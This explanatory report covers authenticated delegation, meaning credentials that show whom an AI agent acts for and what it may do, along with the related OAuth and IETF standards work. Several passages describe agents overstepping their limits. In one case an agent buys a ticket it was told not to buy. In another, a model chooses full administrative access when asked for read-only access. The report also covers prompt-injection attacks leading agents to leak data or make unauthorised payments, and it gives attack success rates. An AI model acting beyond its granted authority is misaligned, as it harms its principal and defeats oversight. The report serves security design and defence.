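# Authenticated delegation: credentials proving whom an AI agent acts for

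## What problem is authenticated delegation meant to solve?

Authenticated delegation is a proposed way to give an AI agent limited authority to act online, in a form that the websites and services it uses can check. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and services to carry out someone's tasks with little supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

Often the easiest way to have an AI agent act for its principal is to let it log in as the principal. The agent enters the principal's password or reuses a logged-in browser session, and the service treats it as an ordinary customer. Suppose a customer tells an agent to compare flight prices without buying anything, and the agent buys a ticket anyway. The airline's records will show that the customer bought it, with no sign that software made the purchase or that the customer had told it not to. In *Identity Management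 for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) reports that services often log an agent's calls in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of 16 January 2025, proposed a credential that an AI agent would carry to show who sent it and what it may do. The credential would build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind app permissions and "log in with" buttons. A revised version, *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper with a new section of alternative views. It argues that "perfect should not be the enemy of good" in response to the concerns listed there: friction for developers, dependence on large identity providers,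 errors in turning plain-language permissions into rules, and difficulty at scale.

Both versions present an argument and a design sketch, but report no experiment or implementation. The design uses three tokens (signed digital records that a program presents to a service), one each for the user, the agent and the grant of authority between them. The ICML version mentions prototypes by others, some built in response to the preprint. Tobin South, the first author, was also lead editor of the OpenID Foundation whitepaper, so the whitepaper is not independent support for the need for delegation.

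### What a third party should be able to verify

South and colleagues define authenticated delegation by what it lets a third party check. The third party may be a website, a company's software or another AI agent. It must be able to verify:

- that it is dealing with an AI agent;
- that the agent acts on behalf of a specific human user;
- that the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific action.

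A password login fails this test almost completely, because it shows the service only which account is in use. Meeting just one of the conditions doesn't help much either. A website's operator can detect a bot without knowing whose it is, or know whose it is without knowing whether the owner agreed to a purchase.

The second condition would be met by a link to an email account, a stronger form of digital identity, or a user account inside an organisation. With an email account, "a specific human user" may mean no more than whoever controls that address. How much a service learns about the principal therefore depends on the underlying identity system, which the proposal takes as given.

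Authentication means confirming who or what an entity is, and authorization means deciding what an authenticated entity may do. A service can get the first right and the second wrong, for example by correctly recognising an employee's AI agent and then giving it access to payroll files it should not see. South and colleagues use auditability more narrowly than usual, to mean that all parties can inspect claims and credentials and verify that nobody has altered them. Somebody must separately keep a record of what the agent does.

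### OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a user give one program access to data or functions held by another service without sharing a password. For example, a calendar service might want to read a user's itinerary from an airline. The calendar service typically sends the user's browser to a login page that the airline trusts, where the user logs in, reviews the requested access and approves it. The browser then returns to the calendar service with a short-lived code, which the service exchanges for an access token. The calendar service attaches this token to each request, and the airline checks it before responding.

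The calendar service never sees the airline password. Its token also has a scope, the set of actions or resources the permission covers, so a token for reading itineraries does not let the service cancel a flight. The token can also keep working while the user is offline, which South and colleagues describe as a key requirement behind OAuth 2.0. This matters even more for an AI agent that works through the night.

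OAuth 2.0 controls what the calendar service may fetch, but it was not designed to tell a service who the user is. OpenID Connect adds this. An OpenID Provider, such as Google, authenticates the user and issues an identity token. A merchant that receives the token can check it with the provider and get more information about the user. The central idea of authenticated delegation is to extend this arrangement to AI agents. A user would register an agent with the provider, and a merchant could then ask the provider about both the agent and the user.

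### Impersonation and delegation

The distinction between an agent that impersonates its user and one that represents its user predates the current interest in AI agents. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020), an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, defines both cases. Under impersonation, party A receives rights that belong to party B and is indistinguishable from B wherever those rights apply. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and explicitly acts as B's representative, with some of B's rights. A delegation token typically carries information about both parties.

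Jones and colleagues point out that an impersonation token can be narrow in scope, short-lived or limited to a single use. But it doesn't show that a second party is involved. An airline could cap an impersonating agent's spending at $500 and still be unable to tell afterwards whether the agent or the customer spent the money.

Ordinary OAuth 2.0 arguably provides delegation already, since the calendar service is a separate program with its own identifier and the airline can see which program is calling. Opinions differ on how far this carries over to AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, argues that unmodified OAuth 2.0 pushes developers either into impersonation, where the agent replays the user's token, or into broad and permanent access keys. It attributes this to OAuth 2.0's assumption that a person consents on the spot and that access involves a single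 step from one program to one service. South finds that existing OAuth frameworks work well when an agent operates within one organisation's systems while the user is present. South's view seems closer to the truth, because a developer can register an agent as a program in its own right.

According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activity across the parties it deals with, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them. An agent planning a holiday may well deal with an airline, a hotel and a bank, and create a sub-agent to do part of the search.

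### Why earlier means fell short

A user can tell an agent what not to do. South and colleagues consider a user who pastes credit card details and a budget into an agent's instructions. Whether the agent stays within the budget then depends on the model following the instruction and on nobody subverting it through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. The merchant never sees the budget. Controls that an AI company applies, such as blocking certain websites, may also restrain the agent without showing the service at the other end what the limits are.

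Websites' own means of dealing with bots are weak in a different way. Each web request can carry a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. An AI company could put its agent's name there, or even its user's. But the string is only text, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that any attacker could mimic a system name in such a request. A website can also list the parts that particular bots should stay out of in a file called robots.txt, but this relies on the same self-declared names and on voluntary compliance. A rule against a company's bot also covers every request under that name, whether the bot is gathering training data or renewing a user's library book.

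The problem is clearest with agents that operate a web browser. OpenAI's Operator let users log in to websites and then kept the login as cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. South and colleagues call this insecure and say it limits the user's ability to revoke access, control permissions or audit the agent's actions. They also consider it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's clicks from its user's. A credential would help only if the agent presented it and the website had some reason to ask for it, since both the agent and the user can still use the ordinary login page.

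The Model Context Protocol (MCP) was the most promising of the existing means. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The January 2025 preprint found it "extremely useful" but too limited, because it covered communication and, optionally, access control, without broader identity management. This criticism is now partly out of date, because on 26 March 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) listed a new authorization framework among its major changes. The framework is based on OAuth 2.1, a stricter successor to OAuth 2.0.

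The gap has narrowed but not closed. In its 28 July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional for implementers. Where developers do implement it, a server must check that each token it receives is meant for that server. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a November survey, describes the resulting permissions as coarse-grained. In October 2025, South judged that the identifier an MCP program receives on registration was not enough to identify an AI agent.

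### What the authors built on

The delegation proposal drew much of its material from two 2024 papers. One, on IDs for AI systems, was led by Alan Chan, who also co-authored the delegation proposal. Chan and colleagues wanted an ID for each instance of a system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would pair a unique identifier with attributes such as safety documentation, past incidents or links to other agents that the instance had created. They chose instances because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one of them. They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people, with services still open to systems that have no ID. Such an ID describes the agent but does not by itself establish that a particular person gave the agent permission for anything.

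The other paper, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), proposed a credential that proves its holder is a real person and discloses nothing else. Each issuer would give a person at most one, and neither issuers nor websites could trace its use from one website to another. South and Cedric Whitney worked on both this paper and the delegation proposal. One suggested use of the credential was to show that a real person stands behind an AI agent, so that a website could suspend that person's credential if the agent misbehaved. Adler and colleagues expected that "a fuller framework" for verifying agents and their principals would be necessary when a website needs to know who that person is. Authenticated delegation is an attempt at such a framework, but it gives up some of the anonymity that personhood credentials were meant to protect, at least when the service learns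 the user's identity.

### Five claimed uses

South and colleagues claim five uses for authenticated delegation, each with a hypothetical example. The most straightforward is safe access to tools. An agent that books a holiday can search the web without special permission, but it needs authority to read a calendar or buy a ticket. They propose keeping card details out of the prompt and having the agent present its authorization to a booking service, which stores the card securely and enforces an explicit spending limit. The limit then holds even if the agent misreads its instructions.

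A second use is to tell a service what an agent cannot do. In the paper's example, a physician uses an AI agent for diagnostic recommendations in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with basic credentials, and the portal assumes it has a physician's full capabilities. The patient's records include a video assessment with a specialist's voice recording. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis from the written records alone, and the physician risks a misinformed treatment decision. If the credential had stated the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

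The example is plausible, but it would require the portal to read the stated limits, compare them with the contents of the file and act on the mismatch. In the preprint's example, the agent did add a standard caveat that it had not used all the available information, and people overlooked it. A flag from the portal may be harder to miss than a line at the end of a diagnosis, though that depends on the portal's design as much as on the credentials.

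Verification also has to work between agents. If a hospital's AI agent submits a claim to an insurer's AI agent, each needs to verify that the other represents the organisation it names. Otherwise, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and file fraudulent claims, or the insurer's agent could reject valid claims because it doubts their origin. An encrypted connection protects the conversation but does not establish that the other side has authority to speak for a hospital. The principals in this example are organisations, whereas the paper's definition refers to a human user.

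The fourth use is protecting online spaces for people. A forum or social network that wants to keep out fake personas could require proof that its members are human. This would also shut out agents that do useful work for members, such as looking up information about a user's friends to help draft an email. With authenticated delegation, the platform could admit agents that identify themselves as agents and have a verified person behind them. The preprint applies this to Australia's social media ban for young people, where age checks might accidentally block such agents.

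Finally, authenticated delegation is meant to keep contexts apart. The proposal draws on contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. An assistant would hold one credential for work and another for personal matters, and services would refuse actions that cross the boundary, such as using work documents to fill in a personal form. This can work at the point of access, where the employer's document store can reject the personal credential. It is less clear whether it works when a single assistant holds both credentials and keeps everything it has read in one memory. The service receiving the personal form gets only the finished text, and a valid credential does not show where that text came from.

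## How would the credentials work, and what have standards bodies adopted?

Authenticated delegation adds two steps to an ordinary "log in with" flow. The user registers an AI agent, and then issues a token that sets out what the agent may do. The full sequence, as South and colleagues describe it, runs roughly like this:

1. The user logs in to an OpenID Provider.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider as the user's delegate.
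3. The user issues a delegation token that authorises the agent to carry out certain tasks.
4. The agent presents its tokens to a website, another service or another agent.
5. The service checks the tokens, with the provider's help where necessary, and allows or refuses the request.

Registration would reuse existing OAuth 2.0 methods for registering programs. Many users might never notice step 2, because an AI company could register each new assistant in the background when a customer creates it.

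The login in step 1 ties each registration to an account. MCP once let any program register itself with a server, and South calls this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

### What the three tokens contain

The tokens rely on digital signatures and hashes. A signer creates a signature with a private key, which only the signer should hold, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody alters a signed token, the check fails. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data. In practice, two different tokens will not have the same hash.

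The **user's ID token** is the ordinary OpenID Connect identity token, which the provider signs.

The **agent-ID token** carries information about the agent, which could be just a unique identifier or could include documentation, capabilities, known limitations and links to other AI systems.

The **delegation token** connects the other two. It contains a reference to each, such as a hash. The hashes stop an attacker from attaching a broad delegation token to a different agent. The token also states the scope of the agent's authority and conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. It may also include a summary of the agent's goal and an audit address for recording what the agent does.

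An agent's identifier could refer to a piece of software or to a particular running copy of it, and it is not obvious which it should be. Heather Flanagan, a consultant who follows identity standards, reports that engineers discussed this in November 2026. She explains in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that OAuth has not always distinguished between the two. Chan and colleagues chose the running copy for their IDs. South and colleagues allow this but do not require it.

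### An illustrative flight booking

Suppose a user tells an AI agent that it may book flights on one site for up to $600 until Friday. This example is illustrative and does not come from the paper. The tokens might contain the following:

| Token | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Issuer | The user's OpenID Provider |
| | User | User 4821 |
| | Signature | The provider's |
| Agent-ID token | Agent | Agent 77 |
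| | Limitations | Cannot make phone calls |
| Delegation token | Hash of the user's ID token | Matches user 4821's token |
| | Hash of the agent-ID token | Matches agent 77's token |
| | Scope | Book flights on this site, up to $600 in total |
| | Expiry | Friday, 23:59, in the user's time zone |
| | Revocation address | Where the site can check that the user has not withdrawn permission |
| | Audit address | Where the site can record the booking |
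| | Signature | The user's |

When the agent tries to buy a ticket, the site would make these checks:

1. A provider that the site trusts signed the user's ID token.
2. The agent-ID token is valid, and the program presenting it is agent 77.
3. The signature on the delegation token is valid.
4. Both hashes match the tokens presented.
5. The delegation token has not expired, and the user has not revoked it.
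6. The purchase is within scope.

The agent first asks to buy a ticket for $540. All six checks succeed, and the site sells the ticket.

If the agent had instead chosen a ticket for $640, the first five checks would still succeed, because the tokens are genuine and current. The sixth would fail because the price is above $600, and the site would refuse the sale.

The user's limit of "up to $600" could apply to each booking or to all of them together. In the table, it is a total, so only $60 remains after the $540 purchase. The site has to keep the running total because the signed token does not change when the agent spends money. The site would also need a rule for accepting a delegation token that refers to an expired login, because ID tokens usually expire much sooner than a permission that lasts until Friday.

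The second check matters if someone steals the tokens. Many OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which work "a little like cash" because anyone who has one can use it (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). DPoP, an existing OAuth extension, ties a token to a key and requires the program using the token to prove that it holds that key. South and colleagues have the agent's owner control the agent's keys, so a similar check could work here.

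### Who signs the delegation token?

South and colleagues don't settle who issues the delegation token. In their main design, the user issues and signs it. In the preprint's appendix on identifiers, the OpenID Provider issues it, based on the identifier the agent received at registration.

If the user signs, they need a private signing key, which most people who log in with an email account do not have. A phone, browser or digital wallet would have to create and store the key, and the user would need a way to replace it after losing the device. The booking site would also need the matching public key and a reason to believe it belongs to user 4821. The provider could vouch for this, for example by including the public key in the ID token. South and colleagues expect any service that trusts the provider to be able to verify the delegation token, but a service can do so only if the provider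 vouches for the user's key in some such way.

The advantage is better evidence that the user agreed, because a provider could not fake the user's signature without also vouching for a false key. The evidence is weaker if an AI company keeps the user's key on its own servers and signs for the user.

If the provider issues the token, the user only has to approve the request on the provider's website. The provider can sign the token with the kind of key it already uses for ID tokens, and services can already check those signatures. But the booking site has no evidence that the user agreed except the provider's statement. The provider also learns the terms of each grant.

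The provider-issued version seems much easier to introduce, and it fits better with the aim of compatibility with existing systems. The user-signed version would be more useful if a user later denied approving a purchase.

### Checks between agents with different providers

A booking site can simply decide which providers it trusts. The process is more complicated when two agents need to check each other and their principals use different providers. Take a hospital's agent that wants to submit a claim to an insurer's agent:

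1. The hospital's agent presents its credential.
2. The insurer's agent asks the hospital's provider to confirm the credential. The provider does not answer unknown parties, so the insurer's agent must also present its own agent-ID token.
3. The hospital's provider asks the insurer's provider whether that token is valid.
4. If it is, the hospital's provider confirms the hospital agent's credential.
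5. The insurer's agent presents its own credential, and the hospital's agent checks it in the same way.

This requires federation, in which providers accept each other's confirmations. It also requires identifiers that work across providers. An ordinary OAuth client identifier has meaning only for the provider that registered it.

Federation may be difficult to arrange between organisations with no existing relationship. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that current token mechanisms suit a single trust domain, roughly the systems under one organisation's control, and do not adequately handle authority that passes repeatedly between agents. If Reece is right, this part of the design has the least infrastructure to build on.

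### Verifiable credentials as an alternative

A verifiable credential is a signed statement in a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body for the web. Its holder can present it without the issuer taking part each time. South and colleagues suggest that the agent could carry its OpenID tokens inside a verifiable credential, which would leave the rest of the design unchanged. As an alternative, they suggest replacing the entire OpenID Connect flow with verifiable credentials.

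Replacing the flow would improve privacy, because a central provider would no longer need to handle every check and the agent could reveal only the claims that a service needs. In the flight example, the agent might show that someone had authorised it to spend $600 without revealing the person's name. Flanagan similarly notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. However, a credential that hides the person's name would not meet the paper's own condition that the service can verify a specific human user. A pseudonym might be a workable compromise.

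Verifiable credentials would take more engineering than OpenID Connect, which has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting each one to its intended service. Developers would have to reproduce these functions for verifiable credentials, and each check may need a new signature verification or a lookup in a shared ledger. South and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid, such as an agent-ID token that contains a verifiable credential with detailed information about the agent. Services that need only the familiar login could ignore the extra information.

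### The OpenID Foundation's single token

The OpenID Foundation whitepaper of October 2025 describes a more compact arrangement, in which one access token names both the user and the agent. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent.

This follows RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for token exchange. A program sends the user's token and the agent's token to an authorization server, which returns the combined token. In the flight example, "sub" would contain user 4821 and "act" would contain agent 77. The authorization server signs the token, so the user does not need a signing key.

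The two fields identify who is involved but do not express the $600 limit, so the server and the booking site would still have to agree on another field for it. The single token also lacks the user's own signature and describes the agent in less detail unless developers add more fields. It still seems the more practical starting point because its basic format is already a standard.

Both designs are best suited to an agent with one user. South points out that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team, such as one in a group chat whose members have different permissions.

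### What standards bodies had adopted by December 2026

No standards body appears to have adopted the delegation token that South and colleagues proposed. The token builds on adopted standards for OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, token exchange and verifiable credentials. These all predate the proposal, and none is specific to AI agents.

Much of the new work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published OAuth 2.0 and RFC 8693. Anyone can submit a draft. A working group may then adopt it, which means the group takes over its development. The draft still has to go through review before the IETF publishes it, and many drafts are never published.

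*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices for applying existing standards to AI agents, without defining new protocols. Its authors' employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's WIMSE working group, which covers identity for software that runs across multiple systems, had adopted the document and replaced it with its own version, which is still a draft. Kasselman and colleagues labelled their July version "informational", an IETF category for documents that do not set a standard.

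Work on delegation itself is less settled. In June 2026 the OAuth working group was sorting through seven overlapping drafts on how delegation should work. Its notes (IETF, 2026) include the question of whether to try to combine them or whether it was "way too early". The group held more meetings in the autumn, but Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal there does not mean the group has accepted it as a standard.

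The delegation token could include an audit address, but South and colleagues do not define a common format for records of what agents do. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed a working group to develop one and to work out how to carry information about the user's intent and the agent's authority from one service to the next. The IETF declined the initial request for a session on 6 July, according to the proposal's history.

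AUDIT got a "birds of a feather" session at IETF 127, held in San Francisco on 14–20 November. These sessions are for discussing whether there is a basis for new work, and they cannot adopt standards. The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the proposed group's scope and charter.

*Who's Driving* (2026), a slide deck from April, lists a formal push in February by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to speed up the adoption of identity and authorization for agents, which is different from issuing a standard.

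There is little sign that the delegation proposal directly caused this activity. The clearest evidence of its influence is the few prototypes that South and colleagues trace to their preprints. The OpenID Foundation whitepaper is also closely connected to the proposal. South, Dazza Greenwood and Alex Pentland worked on both, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents them together.

The link to the IETF is looser. Jeff Lombardo is an author of both the whitepaper and the draft that WIMSE adopted, and the whitepaper's acknowledgments include two of the draft's other authors, Aaron Parecki and Nick Steele. The groups overlap, but the draft's stated basis is WIMSE's own architecture and OAuth 2.0. AUDIT and the NIST work are best treated as parallel efforts unless better evidence of a link appears. The same goes for MCP. Its July 2026 revision included six refinements to its use of OAuth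 and OpenID Connect, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

### Repeated sign-ins and complexity

The first objection South and colleagues list in the ICML version is friction. Critics may argue that the system's complexity will slow innovation and discourage adoption, and that smaller developers will choose something simpler.

An agent that plans a trip might need separate approvals for an airline, a hotel and a car rental company. South and colleagues compare this to setting up a new email program, where the user has to log in repeatedly to authorise different services. The agent could skip the full login flow and present its delegation token directly, but the services would have less assurance that the token is current and valid. South and colleagues also concede that the OpenID Connect flow may be unnecessarily heavy compared with verifiable credentials.

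An OAuth extension named User-Managed Access could reduce the burden by letting a user set rules in one place and apply them to several agents. AI companies could also act as OpenID Providers, which South and colleagues believe would not change the user experience. But if everything happens in the background, the delegation token is weaker evidence that the user knowingly granted the permissions. Asking more often may not fix this, because South expects users to face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex.

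The authors reply that even an imperfect system would bring immediate security benefits, start a discussion about how best to manage permissions, and give later improvements a basis. This is persuasive for a company that controls both its agents and the services they use, because it can require the credentials and check them itself. It is less persuasive for the open web, where a booking site would have to pay for the checks before many agents carried the tokens, and developers would have little reason to add the tokens before many sites checked them.

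Experience with MCP suggests that friction is a serious concern. According to *Who's Driving*, 53% of MCP servers still use static API keys, fixed secrets that usually work until someone revokes them, even though MCP had by then offered an OAuth-based alternative for about a year. Developers probably stayed with static keys for convenience, though the figure does not show their reasons. The prototypes that South and colleagues describe in the ICML version are also fairly simple. They often rely on one-time approval in a browser and do little to identify the agent itself.

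## Can the credentials keep an AI agent within its limits?

A delegation token can hold an AI agent only to limits that someone has written down and software can check. South and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. Task scoping specifies which actions the agent may carry out, from drafting a financial report to adding a single database entry. Resource scoping specifies which information, tools and other resources it may use or change.

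"Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents" bases an agent's limits on resource scoping, which means restricting the resources the agent can use. An administrator can usually list resources, group them and attach a rule to each. If a rule makes a folder read-only, the operating system can reject every attempt to write to it, even if the agent misread its instructions or fell for a prompt injection, because the software enforcing the rule doesn't use a language model. Companies already have software of this kind, and the same rules work for ordinary scripts.

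Limits on tasks are harder to enforce because ordinary software has no simple way to tell whether a series of file edits amounts to "drafting a financial report". South and colleagues therefore treat plain-language limits on tasks as guidance and use the resource rules as a backup.

But resource rules are blunt. An agent that needs write access to a folder to update a project schedule may also be able to overwrite everything else there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar problem in OAuth. A scope such as "files.read" does not specify the purpose of the task, which documents are relevant, who may receive their contents or that the permission should end when the task does. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry more detail about a particular transaction, but the service still has to interpret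 and enforce it.

### Turning an instruction into access rules

Rules for every folder, database and website can become long, and each system may need its own format. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft them. Their example has three steps:

1. The user writes that the agent may read and write to the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not access financial folders.
2. A language model turns this into formal rules, which list the projectAlpha resources and explicitly deny access to "financials2023".
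3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them.

Ordinary software then enforces the approved rules, so a mistake by the model matters only if it gets past the user.

The instruction itself may be unclear. In the paper's wording, the user tells the agent to stay out of "the folders with financial folders". Taken literally, this bars any folder that contains a financial folder, which could include the projectAlpha directory. A capable model would probably guess what the user meant, but it would have more trouble guessing whether a budget spreadsheet inside projectAlpha counts as financial.

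The model may also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, and South and colleagues don't give one either, leaving tests of the translation step to future work. They also warn that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write broader rules than the user intended.

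Rules that were correct when approved can go out of date. For example, if a rule lets an agent read everything in the projectAlpha directory except the "financials2023" folder, the agent can also read a "financials2024" folder that a colleague adds later.

Restrictions can also disappear after approval, when a system converts the policy into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to one named recipient. The policy records both restrictions correctly, but the credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then validate the credential without error and still let the agent send a different document to someone else. To prevent this, the survey requires that the credentials and checks allow no effect that the approved policy forbids.

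### How well do people review permissions?

South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in a policy, especially a long one. They also worry that users will approve requests by reflex, which they call "prompt fatigue". Coding agents provide some evidence on this, because they often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. This rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

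In a more informative, controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

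Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the study measured. The decline over a session fits the concern about prompt fatigue well.

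In the projectAlpha workflow, the user reviews one policy instead of approving every action, and people may be better at reviewing a policy. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, although many may reject plans only because they want different code.

The standing rules that users write themselves are less encouraging. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. A user who approves such a rule has reviewed a policy that barely limits the agent.

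South and colleagues recommend formal rules for common situations and approval requests for rare or sensitive ones. This seems sensible given how quickly the testers' attention declined. But the system must recognise which actions are sensitive, and a mistake could let a dangerous action through without a request.

### Harmful actions within the limits

A correct policy can still permit a harmful action. In the flight-booking example, a prompt injection on a travel website might lead the agent to buy a $590 ticket to the wrong city. The tokens would be genuine and the price below the $600 limit, so the booking site would sell the ticket.

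A credential cannot rule this out, because it does not show why the agent chose the purchase. *AI Identity* notes that even a perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate a moment later because of prompt injection, a mistaken tool call or a change in the model's behaviour. A more precise scope would help in some cases. If the user had specified the destination, the site could have refused to sell the ticket. But the user would have to anticipate every detail that matters, and people use agents partly to avoid deciding all of those details themselves.

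South and colleagues claim, more narrowly, that resource permissions limit the harm a deceived agent can do. This claim holds up well. The flight agent can waste at most $600, while an agent with the user's card number could spend far more. The protection depends on keeping the permissions narrow and putting a check on every route to the resource.

Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files, even if each permission looks reasonable on its own. Surapani and colleagues add that an assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of these would reveal alone.

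Prompt injection succeeds much more often against some systems than others. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs used injected text to try to make agents leak data, commit fraud or steal login details. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on software available in July 2026. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without their extra safeguards. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so the comparison between companies may not generalise. Even a low success rate could matter for an agent that reads thousands of web pages, which is a good reason to limit what it can do after an attack succeeds.

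### When one agent delegates to another

South and colleagues extend their approach to agents that pass work to other agents. In their example, a user asks Alice, a project management agent, for financial data. Alice forwards the request to Bob, an accounting agent, with a description of what the user has authorised. Bob replies with a structured interpretation, such as read-only access to the total amount and vendor name columns of a dataset named "transactions2025". The user or Alice approves this, and the system logs it.

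The aim is attenuation, which means that each further delegation may narrow the scope but never widen it. If Alice may only read a dataset, she may let Bob read two of its columns but not edit them.

The example leaves much of the enforcement to the agents. Bob interprets the limits on its own work, and Alice can approve the interpretation without asking the user. If a prompt injection has deceived Alice, that approval provides little protection. An accounting agent may also have access to far more than two columns for its other work, so something outside Bob must enforce the narrower limits while it handles this request.

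Surapani and colleagues describe what could happen otherwise. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential for making payments, so the payment service accepts the request. The service has no way to detect that the user authorised only a summary.

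### What does token exchange record?

In *AIP*, which proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, Prakash (2026) argues that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the original chain of authorization.

Jones and colleagues state in RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, that the "act" field can represent a whole chain of delegation. For example, a token could name the user as its subject and Bob as the current actor, with Alice nested inside as the earlier actor.

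The record is optional, however, and it enforces very little. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that names the actor. The standard requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request, and earlier actors are listed only for information. The service therefore does not have to check whether Alice had authority to involve Bob, and the standard does not require Alice and Bob to sign their own steps.

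Token exchange can support attenuation, because the server may issue a token with a narrower scope for the next service. But a careless request can produce broad permissions. For example, a request for "read" and "write" at both a calendar and a bank covers both permissions at both services. Jones and colleagues also note that an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one. Revoking the user's original token may therefore leave Bob's token working unless the developers have added a way to pass on the revocation.

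In the June 2026 IETF draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues aim to fill part of this gap. They find that the standard lacks interoperable rules for preserving and validating a delegation path over several exchanges. They propose six formats, including some that disclose the full chain of actors, part of it or only the current actor.

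### Narrowing a token without the server

Prakash's other objection to OAuth is better founded. Only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope, so an agent has to go back to the server to give a sub-agent less authority. This may be a minor inconvenience inside one company, but between companies the next service also has to trust that server.

The Agent Identity Protocol lets a token's holder narrow the token's scope directly. The user's system signs a first block that sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates work adds another signed block. In Prakash's example, the first block allows search and email with a $5 limit, and the coordinating agent passes on only search with a $1 limit. The receiving service checks the whole chain of blocks and rejects it if any block widens the scope.

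The checks are fast. A token with five delegations took 0.745 milliseconds to verify in one implementation and 0.447 in another. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.75 seconds. Prakash ran these tests on a single machine, so they do not measure the system's performance under heavy use or between data centres.

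Prakash also tested six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts at each. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, while an ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. The ordinary token did not stop attacks that delegated more times than allowed or left out the reason for a delegation, because it had no rules about either. This difference mostly confirms that the new protocol enforces its own additional rules. Prakash did not compare the protocol with a real OAuth 2.1 system, and explicitly excludes harmful actions within the granted scope.

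Attenuating permissions at each delegation may also fail to enforce an overall limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents. Each of them may buy one item, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. Prakash's spending ceilings have the same weakness because they apply to each token and do not track total spending. To prevent the extra purchase, a shared system has to reserve the purchase for one agent before the other can make it.

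### Checking the whole chain at the time of a request

Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that the OAuth extension proposed by South and colleagues treats delegation mainly as a matter of issuing and checking credentials. In their view, it does not address recursive delegation, where agents delegate to further agents, or the accountability this requires. The criticism is somewhat overstated, since the Alice and Bob example deals with a chain and the delegation token can include an audit address. But South and colleagues provide no mechanism for checking the entire chain.

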